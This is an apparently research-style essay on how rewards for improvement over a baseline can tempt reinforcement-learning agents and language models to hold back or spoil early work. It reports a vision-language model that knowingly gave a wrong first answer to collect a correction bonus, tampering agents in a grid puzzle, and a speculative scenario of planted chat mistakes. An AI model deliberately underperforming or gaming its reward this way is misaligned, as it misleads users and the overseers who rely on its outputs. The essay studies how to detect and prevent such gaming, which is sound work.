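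| Weight of the newest result, $\alpha$ | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ | $\gamma = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1 (plain differences) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

This rule weakens the incentive to perform but never reverses it. The agent's total return is 0.09 times its ordinary discounted return, minus a constant for the starting baseline, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

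That changes when the baseline doesn't shrink every part of the reward. Suppose the designer separately subtracts 0.2 for the energy used per unit of performance. With ordinary rewards, the agent gains a net 0.8 per unit, so it works. With the running average as its baseline, it loses about 0.11 per unit and does better by doing nothing.

Economists call this the ratchet effect. Weitzman (1979), in *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives*, modelled an enterprise whose current results help set its future targets, so it has to weigh higher rewards now against harder targets later. Bhaskar, in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, describes how Soviet planners raised a factory's target for later years when it met its plan, which gave the manager less reason to make an effort.

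In an episode with a fixed end and no discounting, an extra unit of reward earned with $n$ steps left adds only $(1-\alpha)^n$ to the agent's total, because it raises the baseline subtracted from the rewards in those $n$ steps. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the unit adds 1 at the last step, 0.35 with ten steps left and 0.005 with fifty. An agent that can choose when to deliver a result will therefore save it for the end. If the effort of earning each unit carries a penalty of 0.2, an agent with 100 steps idles for the first 84 and works for the last 16, since $0.9^{15}$ is just above 0.2 and $0.9^{16}$ is just below.

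These figures all assume that the starting baseline doesn't depend on the agent's results. Suppose instead that the program sets it equal to the agent's first result and gives no reward for that result. Raising the first result by one unit then lowers the later rewards by 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted loss is about 9.1. This reverses the incentive at the first step, so the agent gains by lowering its first result.

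### Following the arrows

Computing the derivative requires a formula for the reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) offers a coarser test that requires only a *causal influence diagram*. This is a drawing with nodes for the agent's decision, each relevant quantity and the reward, and arrows from causes to effects.

They ask whether the agent could use its decision to raise its reward by way of a quantity $X$. More exactly, the agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on $X$ if, under every optimal policy, changing how the decision affects $X$ while keeping its other effects the same would change the expected reward. They prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through $X$ to the reward. An agent that acts many times fits this format if the choice of its whole policy is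 treated as the single decision.

A system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks may gain by changing the user's opinions, because the posts influence those opinions and the opinions influence the clicks. One proposed fix is to reward the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences. The user's opinions may still change, but the changes don't affect the reward.

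If a baseline replaces the opinions in the diagram, the agent can have an incentive to lower it only if a path runs from an early action to the baseline and on to a later reward. That path is missing when the baseline is a group mean used only in the learning rule, because the mean doesn't affect the reward. It is also missing when the baseline is an outside program's score, because the agent's actions don't affect that score.

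Whether an agent can gain by lowering its baseline depends on which decision is being scored. ScheduleNet, a job scheduler, is scored against its own greedy run. In training, the decision is how to build one schedule, which does not affect the baseline, so ScheduleNet cannot gain by lowering it. The choice of which network to use does affect the baseline, because a network with a poor greedy run makes its other schedules look good by comparison. An engineer who trained several networks and kept the one with the best relative score could therefore end up selecting a network for its poor greedy run.

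A path in the diagram is only a reason to examine the incentive more closely. All four reward rules produce the same diagram, although an agent gains nothing from a mid-episode dip under plain differences and a great deal when the rule rewards only increases. Everitt, Carey and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't compare the strength of incentives. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) go further in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, saying that a diagram can establish that such a goal is absent but not that it is present, because an arrow means only that one quantity may depend on another.

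The absence of a path in the diagram is reliable only if the diagram is accurate. If the learner and its reference program share a processor, the learner may be able to slow the reference down, and a reader of a diagram that omits that arrow would wrongly conclude that it can't.

### From an incentive to a learned behaviour

A negative derivative means that an agent would earn more by holding back, but training won't necessarily produce an agent that does. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes three stages. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the agent's score. It is *revealed* if the learning algorithm, given enough capacity and experience, would learn the behaviour more often than by chance. It is *pursued* if the agent behaves that way.

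A short horizon can hide the incentive to lower a baseline. With $\gamma = 0$, the agent's return at each step is only the current reward, so it gets no credit for making a later comparison easier. The gains-only rule then gives it no reason to dip, and a running average doesn't reduce the value of good work, which the formula puts at 1. The end of an episode has the same effect on comparisons with later episodes, but it doesn't remove the incentive to make a first draft worse when the second draft is in the same episode.

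*MONA* (2025) proposes a training method in which the agent maximises only its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. A deliberately bad first draft would then earn nothing unless the overseer approved of it. *MONA* claims to replace multi-step hacks with a kind that is easier to deal with, but not to stop hacks that raise reward within a single step.

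A short horizon does not reliably stop an agent from sacrificing present reward for later reward. Krueger and colleagues built small environments in which an action lowers the present reward and raises a later one, and tested whether short-sighted learners would take it. In one, the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting gives more reward now, while cooperating raises the agent's reward at the next step. An agent with $\gamma = 0$ should always defect, but some learning algorithms produced agents that cooperated.

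In their other test, a program had to predict two random numbers. The best guess for each was zero, but guessing high on one made the other less variable later. Programs trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. The learners then exploited the effect at high rates, although the measure of performance was the same. Selection compares results after many steps, so it favours learners that happened to make their own later predictions easier.

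An improvement reward could go wrong in the same way. Each learner might be too short-sighted to benefit from lowering its baseline, while the procedure that selects among learners favors those that lower it. This is an inference from the similar structure of the two cases, as those experiments did not involve reward baselines. Krueger and colleagues' remedy was to rotate learners among copies of the environment, so that none stayed to benefit from its earlier actions. This worked in the small tests but not well in their simulated news recommender.

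Exploration is another obstacle, because an agent can't learn from behaviour it never tries. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, stresses that the starting model limits what training can reach. Suppose a model answers twice and earns a reward when the second answer is right and the first was wrong. If its first answer is right 99 percent of the time and it corrects half of its mistakes, it earns the reward in only 1 episode in 200. A weaker model that is right half the time and corrects a fifth of its mistakes earns it in 1 episode in 10. The weaker model therefore has more chances to learn that wrong first answers are associated with reward.

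Then the algorithm has to work out which action caused the reward, which is the problem of *credit assignment*. Temporal-difference learning, a common family of methods, updates each value estimate from the estimate for the next state. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of updates these methods need to correct their errors grows exponentially with the delay. Methods that wait for the full return avoid this, but their estimates are very noisy.

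How soon an agent benefits from lowering its baseline depends on the reward rule. If only improvements are rewarded, the agent can benefit from a dip in performance at the next step. If the baseline is a slow running average that starts at the agent's first result, the benefit of a low first result is spread over dozens of steps in shrinking amounts. Other things being equal, training should find the first kind of gaming sooner, even where the second would yield more total reward.

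Everitt, Hutter and colleagues expect these incentives to matter mainly for systems capable enough to use them, but leave open whether using them takes any advanced reasoning. The bicycle agent of 1998 evidently needed none, and neither did the agent in a small grid puzzle that Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. Its task was to collect diamonds, but words in the grid spelled out what counted for reward, and the agent could push them around. Because there were more rocks than diamonds, a standard learning agent quickly found that it earned more by first pushing the reward word so that rocks counted, then collecting rocks. This is tampering rather than gaming a baseline, but in both cases an early action does nothing for the task and makes later rewards easier to earn.

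## Do language models spoil a first answer to be paid for correcting it?

Language models have done this in at least one published training run. An 8-billion-parameter model that reads images and text learned to work out the right answer, state a wrong one and then correct it, because doing so received a higher reward than giving the right answer twice. Other models trained with a bonus for corrections have shown no clear sign of this. Whether a model learns to do it depends largely on whether the training update credits the first answer with the reward for the second.

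### A bonus for fixing mistakes

Designers started rewarding corrections because models were bad at making them. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics problems. After each answer, the researchers told the model that its solution might contain an error and asked for another attempt, without revealing whether the first answer was right. Accuracy fell from 52.6 percent on the first attempt to 41.4 percent on the second. The model fixed a wrong answer on 4.6 percent of the problems and replaced a right one with a wrong one on 15.8 percent.

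When the researchers used ordinary reinforcement learning to reward the second answer, both answers improved but the gap between them didn't grow, because the model soon learned to leave its first answer unchanged. On the training problems, getting the answer right at once and repeating it gets the same reward as making a mistake and fixing it, so the reward gave the model no incentive to learn correction.

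Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards only the second answer and penalises the model if its first answers drift away from those of the original model. (The penalty is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.) The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the reward for the second:

$$\text{bonus} = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ was 10. Fixing a mistake therefore adds 10, and changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts 10.

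### Which answer gets the credit

Over both attempts, the rewards add up to

$$r_1 + r_2 + \alpha(r_2 - r_1) = (1-\alpha)\,r_1 + (1+\alpha)\,r_2$$

With $\alpha = 10$, the total reward is $-9r_1 + 11r_2$. A wrong answer followed by a right one gets 11, while two right answers get 2. If the update credited the first answer with this total, training would strongly favor getting the first answer wrong.

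Spoiling the first answer could increase the reward even if the model could not reliably correct the mistake. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, a SCoRe-trained model fixed 31.9 percent of its wrong first programs and kept 94.3 percent of its right ones. Under whole-trajectory credit, the average reward would have been 11 × 0.319 = 3.5 for a wrong first program and 11 × 0.943 − 9 = 1.4 for a right one.

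SCoRe instead credits each answer with only its immediate reward, as Kumar and colleagues explain in an appendix. This is the same as setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0, so the first answer earns only $r_1$ and the model gains by getting it right. That reward is fixed by the time the model writes the second answer, so the $\alpha r_1$ in the bonus is an ordinary baseline and cancels out on average. Although the bonus looks like a reward for improvement, its average effect is to increase the weight of a correct second answer from 1 to 11.

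With a discount factor above 0, the return that credits the first answer is

$$r_1 + \gamma\left[(1+\alpha)\,r_2 - \alpha r_1\right] = (1-\gamma\alpha)\,r_1 + \gamma(1+\alpha)\,r_2$$

A right first answer lowers the model's reward once $\gamma\alpha$ exceeds 1. Kumar and colleagues tried $\gamma = 0.8$, but with $\alpha = 1$, and the model again learned not to revise. In that run a right first answer by itself still added 0.2 to the reward, so the experiment is little evidence of whether a model would spoil its answers when doing so raises its reward.

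The accuracy figures fit this account. On the mathematics problems, first answers improved from 52.6 to 60.0 percent and second answers reached 64.4 percent. First answers also reached 60.0 percent when the researchers removed the bonus, so the bonus did not lower their accuracy there. On HumanEval, first answers fell from 53.7 to 52.4 percent, a difference of two problems out of 164, while second answers rose from 56.7 to 64.6 percent.

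### A model that learned the trick

Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report the clearest case in *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that answers questions about images, on 10,000 examples to write two complete answers in a single response, separated by a marker. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on ViRL-39k, a collection of visual reasoning questions.

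One version of the training rewarded only the final answer. Accuracy before and after the marker stayed nearly identical, much as in the DeepMind experiments. Another version used a reward table from an earlier method called SRPO:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1.0 |
| Right | Right | 0.75 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −0.25 |

The formula $r_2 - 0.25\,r_1$ gives all four entries. By the derivative test from the last section, a right first answer lowers the model's reward by 0.25 if the second answer stays the same.

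After about 200 training steps, the model began to exploit the table. In Ding and colleagues' example, the task is to find the length AB, given that AC is 25 and the ratio of AB to AC is 2 to 5. In its reasoning, the model calculated 10, checked the result and identified option B as correct. It then gave D as its first answer. After the marker, it repeated the calculation and answered B, which earned it a reward of 1 instead of 0.75.

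Ding and colleagues call the wrong answer deliberate. The transcript doesn't show what, if anything, the model intended, but it does rule out one innocent explanation, that the model couldn't solve the problem. They don't report how often this happened, and a single transcript could be a slip. Their stronger evidence is the training curves, in which they see the exploit emerge over the run. They also report that training became unstable and that the model's reasoning eventually got worse, so the exploit harmed final answers too.

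In this set-up, the first answer gets full credit for the correction because both answers belong to one response, and GSPO, the training algorithm and a relative of GRPO, gives every part of a response the same advantage.

Dividing by the standard deviation probably makes the problem worse. If seven of eight responses to an easy question are right both times and one spoils its first answer and then corrects it, the rewards are seven of 0.75 and one of 1, with a mean of 0.781 and a standard deviation of 0.083. The spoiled response gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38. A lone correct response among seven failures would also get 2.65. The extra 0.25 looks small in the table, but it can have this large effect on questions the model has mastered, where it can be the only difference in reward between responses.

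### When a wrong answer pays

Let $s$ be the chance that the model keeps a right first answer, and $q$ the chance that it corrects a wrong one. Under the SRPO table, a right first answer earns on average

$$0.75\,s - 0.25\,(1-s) = s - 0.25$$

and a wrong one earns $q$. Spoiling therefore pays when

$$q > s - 0.25$$

A model that always keeps its right answers has to correct more than 75 percent of its wrong ones before spoiling the first answer increases its reward. If it keeps 90 percent of its right answers, the threshold is 65 percent.

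The correction rate for genuine mistakes is far below these thresholds. Ding and colleagues tested a sibling model that got 79.8 percent of its first answers right. When they appended the word "Wait" to prompt a second attempt, it corrected a wrong answer in only 0.3 percent of all cases, or about one mistake in 67. But a model that has already found the right answer can state a wrong one first and still have the solution available when it writes the second. Its $q$ is then close to 1, as in the geometry example.

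The exploit therefore earns the most reward on questions the model can already solve, which suggests that the incentive to use it grows with ability. However, a stronger model also makes fewer of the accidental mistakes that could lead it to discover the exploit.

Changing the table to add 0.25 for a right first answer would remove the incentive to spoil it, but the reward would then be $r_2$, which failed to teach correction. Any table that rewards a correction more than two right answers gives the model some reason to spoil the first answer, as long as that answer shares the credit for the correction. A designer who wants to keep the larger reward for corrections without this incentive has to stop the first answer from sharing the credit.

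### Leaving the first answer out of the update

Ding and colleagues did this with *response masking*. In the first stage of their full method, Octopus, each update trains the model only on the second answer. The rewards still come from the same table. Since the first answer is fixed context, the 0.25 deduction acts much like a baseline, and the later correction does not directly reinforce a wrong first answer.

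Even with the mask, learning to write a better second answer can change the first as a side effect, because the same network writes both. Octopus therefore adds a KL penalty that keeps first answers close to those of a reference model, as SCoRe does in its first stage.

The method also reduces the need for the model to make a mistake and fix it within the same response, because the training program builds examples of correction by combining separate responses. It takes eight responses to a question, pairs each first half with each second half to make 64 combinations, and selects 16 for training with a balance of right and wrong final answers. When it needs more right final answers, it prefers combinations whose first answer is wrong.

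In the second stage, the update includes the first answer again only if both answers are right or both are wrong. Training can then improve first answers without reinforcing a wrong one for being corrected later.

Octopus raised average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 62.2 to 71.7 percent. Without the first stage it reached 69.8, and the best ordinary reinforcement learning run in the comparison reached 70.7. The full method works well, but it is unclear which part prevents spoiling, because no run has the mask without the KL penalty and there is no count of spoiled answers before and after the change.

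Ding and colleagues also take the widening gap between first- and second-answer accuracy as evidence that the model was learning to correct itself, but the gap would also widen if the model were spoiling its first answers. The mask and the penalty make spoiling unlikely here, but anyone who reports a gain from self-correction should also report first-answer accuracy.

### A reward with no premium for mistakes

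Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, instead set the rewards so that correcting a wrong answer never earns more than being right from the start. In their method, Self-Disagreement, a model answers a question and then argues against its own answer in a separate context. It then judges whether the opposing answer is right and gives a final answer. Training treats the first and final answers as one trajectory, so the first answer shares the credit for what follows.

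The two researchers, who work at Microsoft Research, write that they have seen the exploit in their own codebase, where a model can degrade its first answer so that there is always something to correct. They don't say which model did this, under what reward, or how often, so this second report is useful but much weaker evidence than the Octopus transcript.

Their reward pays 1 for a right first answer, 1 for a right final answer and 0.4 for a correct ruling. The payment for the final answer doubles if both the first answer and the opposing one were wrong, because the model then has to find the solution afresh. Giving up a right answer costs 0.5, and so does refusing a valid challenge. If the ruling is correct, the totals are:

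| Course of the exchange | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right first answer, right final answer | 2.4 |
| Wrong first answer, right opposing answer, right final answer | 1.4 |
| Wrong first answer, wrong opposing answer, right final answer | 2.4 |
| Right first answer, wrong final answer | 0.9 |

A correction earns at most 2.4, the same as being right both times. It earns only 1.4 when the opposing argument reached the right answer, which happened during training on 38 percent of the items where the first answer was wrong. A model that corrected every one of its mistakes would therefore average 0.38 × 1.4 + 0.62 × 2.4 = 2.02, less than it would earn by being right and staying right. Spoiling first answers could still increase the reward of a model that abandoned more than a quarter of its right answers under challenge, since a right first answer would then earn less than 2.02 on average. The penalty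 for abandoning right answers discourages that behavior.

Abbasloo and Cheng checked whether models spoiled their first answers by comparing first-answer accuracy at the same training step across versions trained with different rewards. First answers tend to improve with training, so using a later checkpoint for one version could hide a loss. They found no drop in the versions trained with the exchange. On nine public benchmarks, the final Qwen3-8B model got 55.6 percent of first answers right, compared with 54.1 percent for a version trained only to answer once. For Gemma-2 9B, a model from a different family, the figures were 36.9 and 37.0 percent.

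An average can hide a few spoiled answers if enough others improve. A more informative comparison is with the version trained to answer once, which can't earn more reward by spoiling its answer. Self-Disagreement does about as well as that version or better. A more direct test would count first responses in which the reasoning reaches the right answer but the stated answer differs, as in the geometry example.

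The researchers also checked whether the model was simply copying the challenger's answer. When final answers earned no reward, 69 percent of them matched the challenger's, compared with 39 to 42 percent in versions where final answers were rewarded. Copying therefore doesn't explain the improvement.

One of their other reward schemes did favour mistakes. It gave only 0.5 for a right first answer and added 0.3 when the model made a correction itself. By the same arithmetic, two right answers scored 1.9, while a correction made against a wrong opposing answer scored 2.7. After 150 steps, first-answer accuracy was 70.6 percent, compared with 71.0 percent under the main reward, a difference of one question out of 327, so there is no visible sign that the model acted on the incentive. However, this was a single run, and the original model solved each training question at most 60 percent of the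 time, which left it fewer chances to withhold an answer it was sure of.

### SCoRe's bonus on other models

Abbasloo and Cheng also trained both of their models with SCoRe at $\alpha = 10$, which is the nearest thing to a test of its bonus outside DeepMind. They measured first answers on the same nine benchmarks:

| First-answer accuracy (percent) | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.3 | 27.0 |
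| SCoRe | 55.3 | 32.9 |
| Other trained versions | 54.1 to 55.6 | 36.9 to 37.1 |

Qwen3-8B showed no sign of spoiling its first answers when trained with SCoRe. Those answers improved about as much as they did with the other methods, even though a wrong answer followed by a right one received a total reward of 11 over the two turns, while two right answers received 2.

How strongly this counts against the exploit depends on which rewards each answer received, and the description, "per turn, with no discounting across turns", is ambiguous. Each answer may have received only its own reward, in which case the model had no incentive to spoil the first one. Or the first answer may have received the second answer's reward in full, in which case the model had a very large incentive to spoil it but didn't learn to. The stage with the bonus lasted 125 steps, while the Octopus exploit appeared after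 about 200, though step counts from different algorithms are hard to compare.

Gemma's result is harder to interpret. Its first answers improved on the original model by 5.9 points but fell about 4 points short of the other trained versions. Spoiling would produce such a shortfall, but so would SCoRe's schedule, because only the last 50 of its 100 training steps rewarded the first answer, and the first 50 kept it near the original model. The results also varied a lot between the three training runs, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points. On one set of hard mathematics problems, SCoRe's first answers were the most accurate of any version, which we would not expect if the model generally spoiled them.

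During SCoRe training on Gemma, 4.8 to 5.4 percent of first attempts were unreadable to the grading program, compared with under 2 percent in the other versions. An unreadable answer counts as wrong, so bad formatting would be about the easiest way to spoil one. The higher rate could equally reflect ordinary formatting errors by a model with less practice at first answers. Reading those attempts would help distinguish these explanations.

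No one appears to have published an independent repeat of the Octopus run. An inexpensive and informative way to repeat it would be to train the same model on the same reward table, with and without credit for the first answer, and count the spoiled answers in each run.

### Mistakes planted for a later conversation

A more speculative worry is that in ordinary chat, a model might learn to plant easy mistakes in one reply and fix them in the next, if the people or models rating its replies prefer a gracious correction to an answer that was right all along. This behaviour has not been observed. When training credits only the latest reply, the model can learn to correct the mistakes it finds, but it gets no reward for having made them.

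Training in rounds might let a model earn reward for correcting mistakes it planted earlier, but it should not favor planting them. If the conversations a model writes in one round serve as prompts in the next, mistakes planted early would provide easy corrections later. However, a tendency to fix errors without making any would earn just as much from the new prompts and lose no reward in the meantime, so training should favor that tendency instead.

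Planting errors would be an advantage only if the benefits returned to the model that planted them. That could happen if designers trained several models separately, each on its own past conversations, and kept the one with the highest score. Selection of this kind led the short-sighted learners studied by Krueger and colleagues to give up present reward for later reward, but those experiments used small artificial environments, and the effect has not been tested in chatbots.

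## Does paying for improvement on past performance teach an agent to hold back?

There appears to be no published case of a trained agent deliberately failing one episode to lower the baseline for the next. A bonus for correcting an earlier answer can reward an agent for spoiling its first answer, because both answers count towards the same return. A baseline built from past episodes usually changes only between episodes, so ordinary training gives the agent no credit for lowering it. Electricity customers face similar baselines without episode boundaries, so they can benefit later from changing a baseline now. A US regulator has penalised a paper mill over allegations that it inflated its baseline.

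### Beating a running average

Nath, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *SIBRE*, reward an agent for beating its own past performance. (The name stands for Self Improvement Based REwards.) Most rewards within an episode stay as they were, but the last one becomes the episode's whole return $G_t$ minus a threshold $\rho_t$. The threshold then moves a little way towards that return:

$$r_{\text{final}} = G_t - \rho_t, \qquad \rho_{t+1} = \rho_t + \beta\,(G_t - \rho_t)$$

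In most of the experiments, $\beta$ was 0.1 or rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. With a threshold of 10, an episode that returns 12 ends with a reward of 2, and one that returns 0 ends with a reward of −10.

The threshold $\rho_t$ stays the same throughout an episode, however the agent plays. Playing badly on purpose therefore earns less, and a learner that maximises its return within each episode can't gain by it.

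A learner that maximised its final rewards over all episodes would not gain by holding back. Suppose it normally returns 10 and the threshold has settled at 10. If it returns 0 once, it earns −10 and the threshold falls to 9. Its next episodes then earn 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which add up to 10 and only cancel the loss. With any discounting, the bad episode is a net loss.

Reward clipping can remove that second protection. Programs that learn Atari games often clip rewards to between −1 and 1 to keep updates stable. If a designer clipped SIBRE's final reward this way, the bad episode would earn −1 instead of −10, while the later episodes would still add up to 10. Only the boundary between episodes would then stop the agent from gaining by doing badly first. Nath and colleagues did not use clipping with SIBRE on the Atari games where the comparison agent used it.

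In experiments, SIBRE usually sped up learning. In a small grid world where the agent has to find a key, open a door and reach some gold, an agent using SIBRE needed fewer training steps, averaged over ten runs, than one using the same algorithm without it. On the Atari game Pong, the worst of five runs with SIBRE did better than the best run without it, although both versions eventually played optimally. On FrozenLake, a simple grid task, SIBRE made little difference at the usual learning rate, but it still learned at low rates where the ordinary algorithm failed. The gains on the Atari games Freeway and Venture are harder to interpret, because only the comparison agent had clipped rewards.

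Nath and colleagues didn't look for deliberately bad episodes, but their curves give some indirect evidence against them. The threshold trails the agent's return and, in one of the grid worlds, visibly settles at the same level. If the agent had kept failing on purpose, the two would have stayed apart. However, the curves are averaged over ten runs, which could hide an occasional bad episode.

The SIBRE paper also offers a proof that its method leads to the same best policy as the original reward. The argument about the threshold is sound, but the proof doesn't account for the formula counting step rewards twice, once as they occur and again as part of $G_t$. Suppose each step costs 0.1, and the agent can reach a prize of 2 in 10 steps or a prize of 4 in 25. The original returns are 1 and 1.5, so the far prize is better. Under SIBRE, the totals before subtracting the threshold are 0.1 and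 −0.9, so the near prize is better. The double counting changes the objective, but the agent can't exploit it by failing.

One experiment removed the episode boundary by using a version of CartPole in which the agent balances a pole indefinitely. The threshold changed every 500 steps, so the agent's return included rewards from after the updates. This could in principle give the agent an incentive to lower the threshold, but with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counted for less than 1 percent of an immediate one. SIBRE again sped up learning.

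### A percentile of recent scores

A score slightly above the average earns almost nothing under SIBRE. Laterre, Cohen and colleagues (2018) made the comparison all-or-nothing in *Ranked Reward*. They wanted to bring the benefits of self-play, in which a program improves by playing an opponent of its own strength, to single-player puzzles. Their program packs boxes into the smallest container it can. Its score is the size of an ideal container with no wasted space divided by the size of the one it achieved, so 1 is perfect. The program stores its last 250 scores, sets the threshold at a chosen percentile of them, and gives a reward of 1 for a score above the threshold and −1 for a score below.

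Ties get a reward of 1 or −1 at random, unless the score is a perfect 1, which always gets a reward of 1. Laterre and colleagues explain that if every tie got 1, the agent could keep collecting rewards at its current level and would have no incentive to improve.

The agent can't gain by playing one game badly. The program adds the current score to the store before it computes the threshold, so a bad score can lower the threshold for the same game. But this can't turn a loss into a win, because a losing score that is made lower still ends up below the threshold or, at best, level with it. Raising a score that already beats the threshold doesn't change the threshold. Each game's reward covers that game alone, so the agent earns nothing from the effect on later games.

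However, a learner that maximised its total reward over many games would have an incentive to play badly. Suppose an agent can reach the same good but imperfect score in every game, and the threshold is the 75th percentile of its scores. If it always reaches that score, every game is a tie and it wins half of them. If it instead plays 76 percent of its games badly, all with the same poor score, that score becomes the threshold. The good games then always win and the bad ones tie, so the agent wins 24 + 38 = 62 percent of its games despite packing much worse. SIBRE's unclipped rule prevents this because its penalty reflects the full size of a failure, whereas a ranked reward penalises a narrow loss as much as a large one.

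The agents showed no sign of holding back in training. Laterre and colleagues compared thresholds at the 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles with a version trained on the raw score, using puzzles with ten boxes. All three versions with thresholds learned faster and reached better solutions than the raw-score version. In two-dimensional packing with the threshold at the 75th percentile, perfect solutions almost completely replaced imperfect ones in the store of recent scores, the opposite of what an agent that kept its threshold low would produce. On puzzles with 20 to 50 boxes, the 50th percentile gave the best final results.

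The agent probably learned less from the raw score because that score barely separates the best solutions. The highest imperfect score was 0.96, only 0.04 below a perfect one, while the ranked rewards for the two can differ by 2. Ranking also adds noise, because an agent can play well and still lose a game if the puzzle was hard. Laterre and colleagues recommend the method only for puzzles of similar difficulty, unless the agent plays each one several times.

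### Rewards for learning something

Other designers reward improvement in what an agent knows. Some tasks give rewards so rarely that an agent may never find one, and so never learn the task (Hare, 2019, *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*). A designer can add a curiosity reward, which is larger when a second network wrongly predicts what the agent will see next. The weakness of this reward is that television static can hold the agent's attention indefinitely, because static never becomes predictable.

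A *learning-progress reward* is based on the fall in prediction error instead. Static gives no reward on average because the predictor never gets better at predicting it. But the earlier error is now a baseline, which the agent influences by choosing what data to collect.

The crudest version rewards the agent for any drop in error from one moment to the next. Walking from the static to a blank wall cuts the error from 1 to 0, so the agent gets a reward of 1 without learning anything. The agent gains nothing from going back and forth if the walk back gives a reward of -1. But if the designer ignores increases in error, the agent gains 1 on each round trip.

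Scoring the old and new predictor on the same data stops this trick. Write $\theta_{\text{old}}$ and $\theta_{\text{new}}$ for the predictor before and after an update, and $L(\theta; D)$ for its error on a set of observations $D$:

$$r = L(\theta_{\text{old}}; D) - L(\theta_{\text{new}}; D)$$

Both predictors fail on the static and both succeed on the wall, so the agent earns no reward in either place. But it can still earn reward through forgetting, because a neural network can lose what it learned in one place while it trains on data from another. Suppose there are two rooms, and the small predictor can only be accurate in one at a time. Each visit cuts the error in the current room from 1 to 0.2 and lets the error in the other room climb back to 1. If $D$ contains only observations from the current room, every visit earns 0.8, and ten round trips earn 16, even though the predictor is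 still accurate in only one room at the end.

This is another form of the gains-only rule, because the predictor's losses occur in a room where its error isn't being measured. If $D$ always contains equal numbers of observations from both rooms, the first visit earns 0.4 and every later one earns 0, since the gain in one room cancels the loss in the other. As long as $D$ stays the same, the total reward is the first error minus the last, so forgetting and relearning can't increase it. In a large world, a designer can only approximate this by testing the predictor on a sample of everything the agent has seen, and the test could still miss forgetting in places the sample doesn't cover.

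The agent can gain reward by making its predictor forget and then relearn only if its return includes both phases. This whole argument follows from arithmetic, but no trained agent appears to have learned this behavior.

### Dividing by a running scale

An agent with steady rewards loses out if it tries the obvious way to exploit a running normaliser, which is to idle while the divisor shrinks and then start work. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 per batch, and the divisor is the square root of a running average of squared rewards, with a weight of 1 percent on the newest batch. Idling for 100 batches loses 100 units of reward, and the smaller divisor later adds back only about 44.

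Dividing by the standard deviation has a more serious flaw. Suppose one method earns 10 or 0 and another earns 5 or 3, each with equal chances. The first averages 5 with a standard deviation of 5, while the second averages 4 with a standard deviation of 1. An agent that settles on the first method earns an average normalised reward of 1, and one that settles on the second earns 4. An agent that maximised normalised reward over its lifetime would therefore choose the second method, which does the task worse.

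Ordinary training divides both options by the current standard deviation. With a divisor of 5 they are worth 1 and 0.8, and with a divisor of 1 they are worth 5 and 4, so the better method scores higher either way. To learn to hold back, the agent would have to receive credit for how its current choice changes later divisors.

Designers can also freeze the normaliser for part of training. Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, trained agents to imitate expert players, using rewards from a second network that also kept changing. They rescaled the rewards with the mean and standard deviation from the last sample of play used to train that network, and held both numbers fixed until they trained it again. The agent could therefore still earn above-average reward by playing better. A fixed shift and a fixed positive scale don't change which policy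 is best, provided the agent can't change the length of the game. If it can, subtracting the mean at every step favours shorter games when rewards are below the mean and longer games when they are above it.

### What could carry credit from one episode to the next

An agent can learn to benefit from lowering a baseline that moves between episodes only if the later gain can reinforce the earlier sacrifice. The agent's return might keep accumulating across updates, as in the endless version of CartPole. A program might select among several learners by their results after many episodes. Or the model might have enough information about its training to plan for the later gain.

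Selection has the best experimental support, from tests by Krueger and colleagues in which an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages a reward of 0, compared with −0.5 for one that always defects. A bad episode that raised later rewards by more than it lost would have the same structure.

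Agents almost always learned to defect when trained with a policy-gradient rule that used only the immediate reward. With population-based training, they often learned to cooperate, and did so more often with larger populations and more frequent selection.

To find the mechanism, Krueger and colleagues then replaced the selection step with a second learning rule that maximised the summed reward over the last few steps. Cooperation appeared only when that sum covered more than one step, which confirms that optimising over a longer period is one way to reveal the incentive. But population-based training had also produced cooperation when it selected after every single step. Their explanation is that an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago, so its current reward tends to be higher, and selection favours cooperating agents because of this correlation.

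The same kind of correlation can mislead a learner that is not subject to selection. In three of five runs, Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for each action, kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time although it was set to value only the immediate reward. It explored 10 percent of the time and otherwise repeated the action it valued most highly. Its estimates therefore mostly reflected the reward of 0 for cooperating after cooperation and −0.5 for defecting after defection, and rarely the 0.5 for defecting after cooperation.

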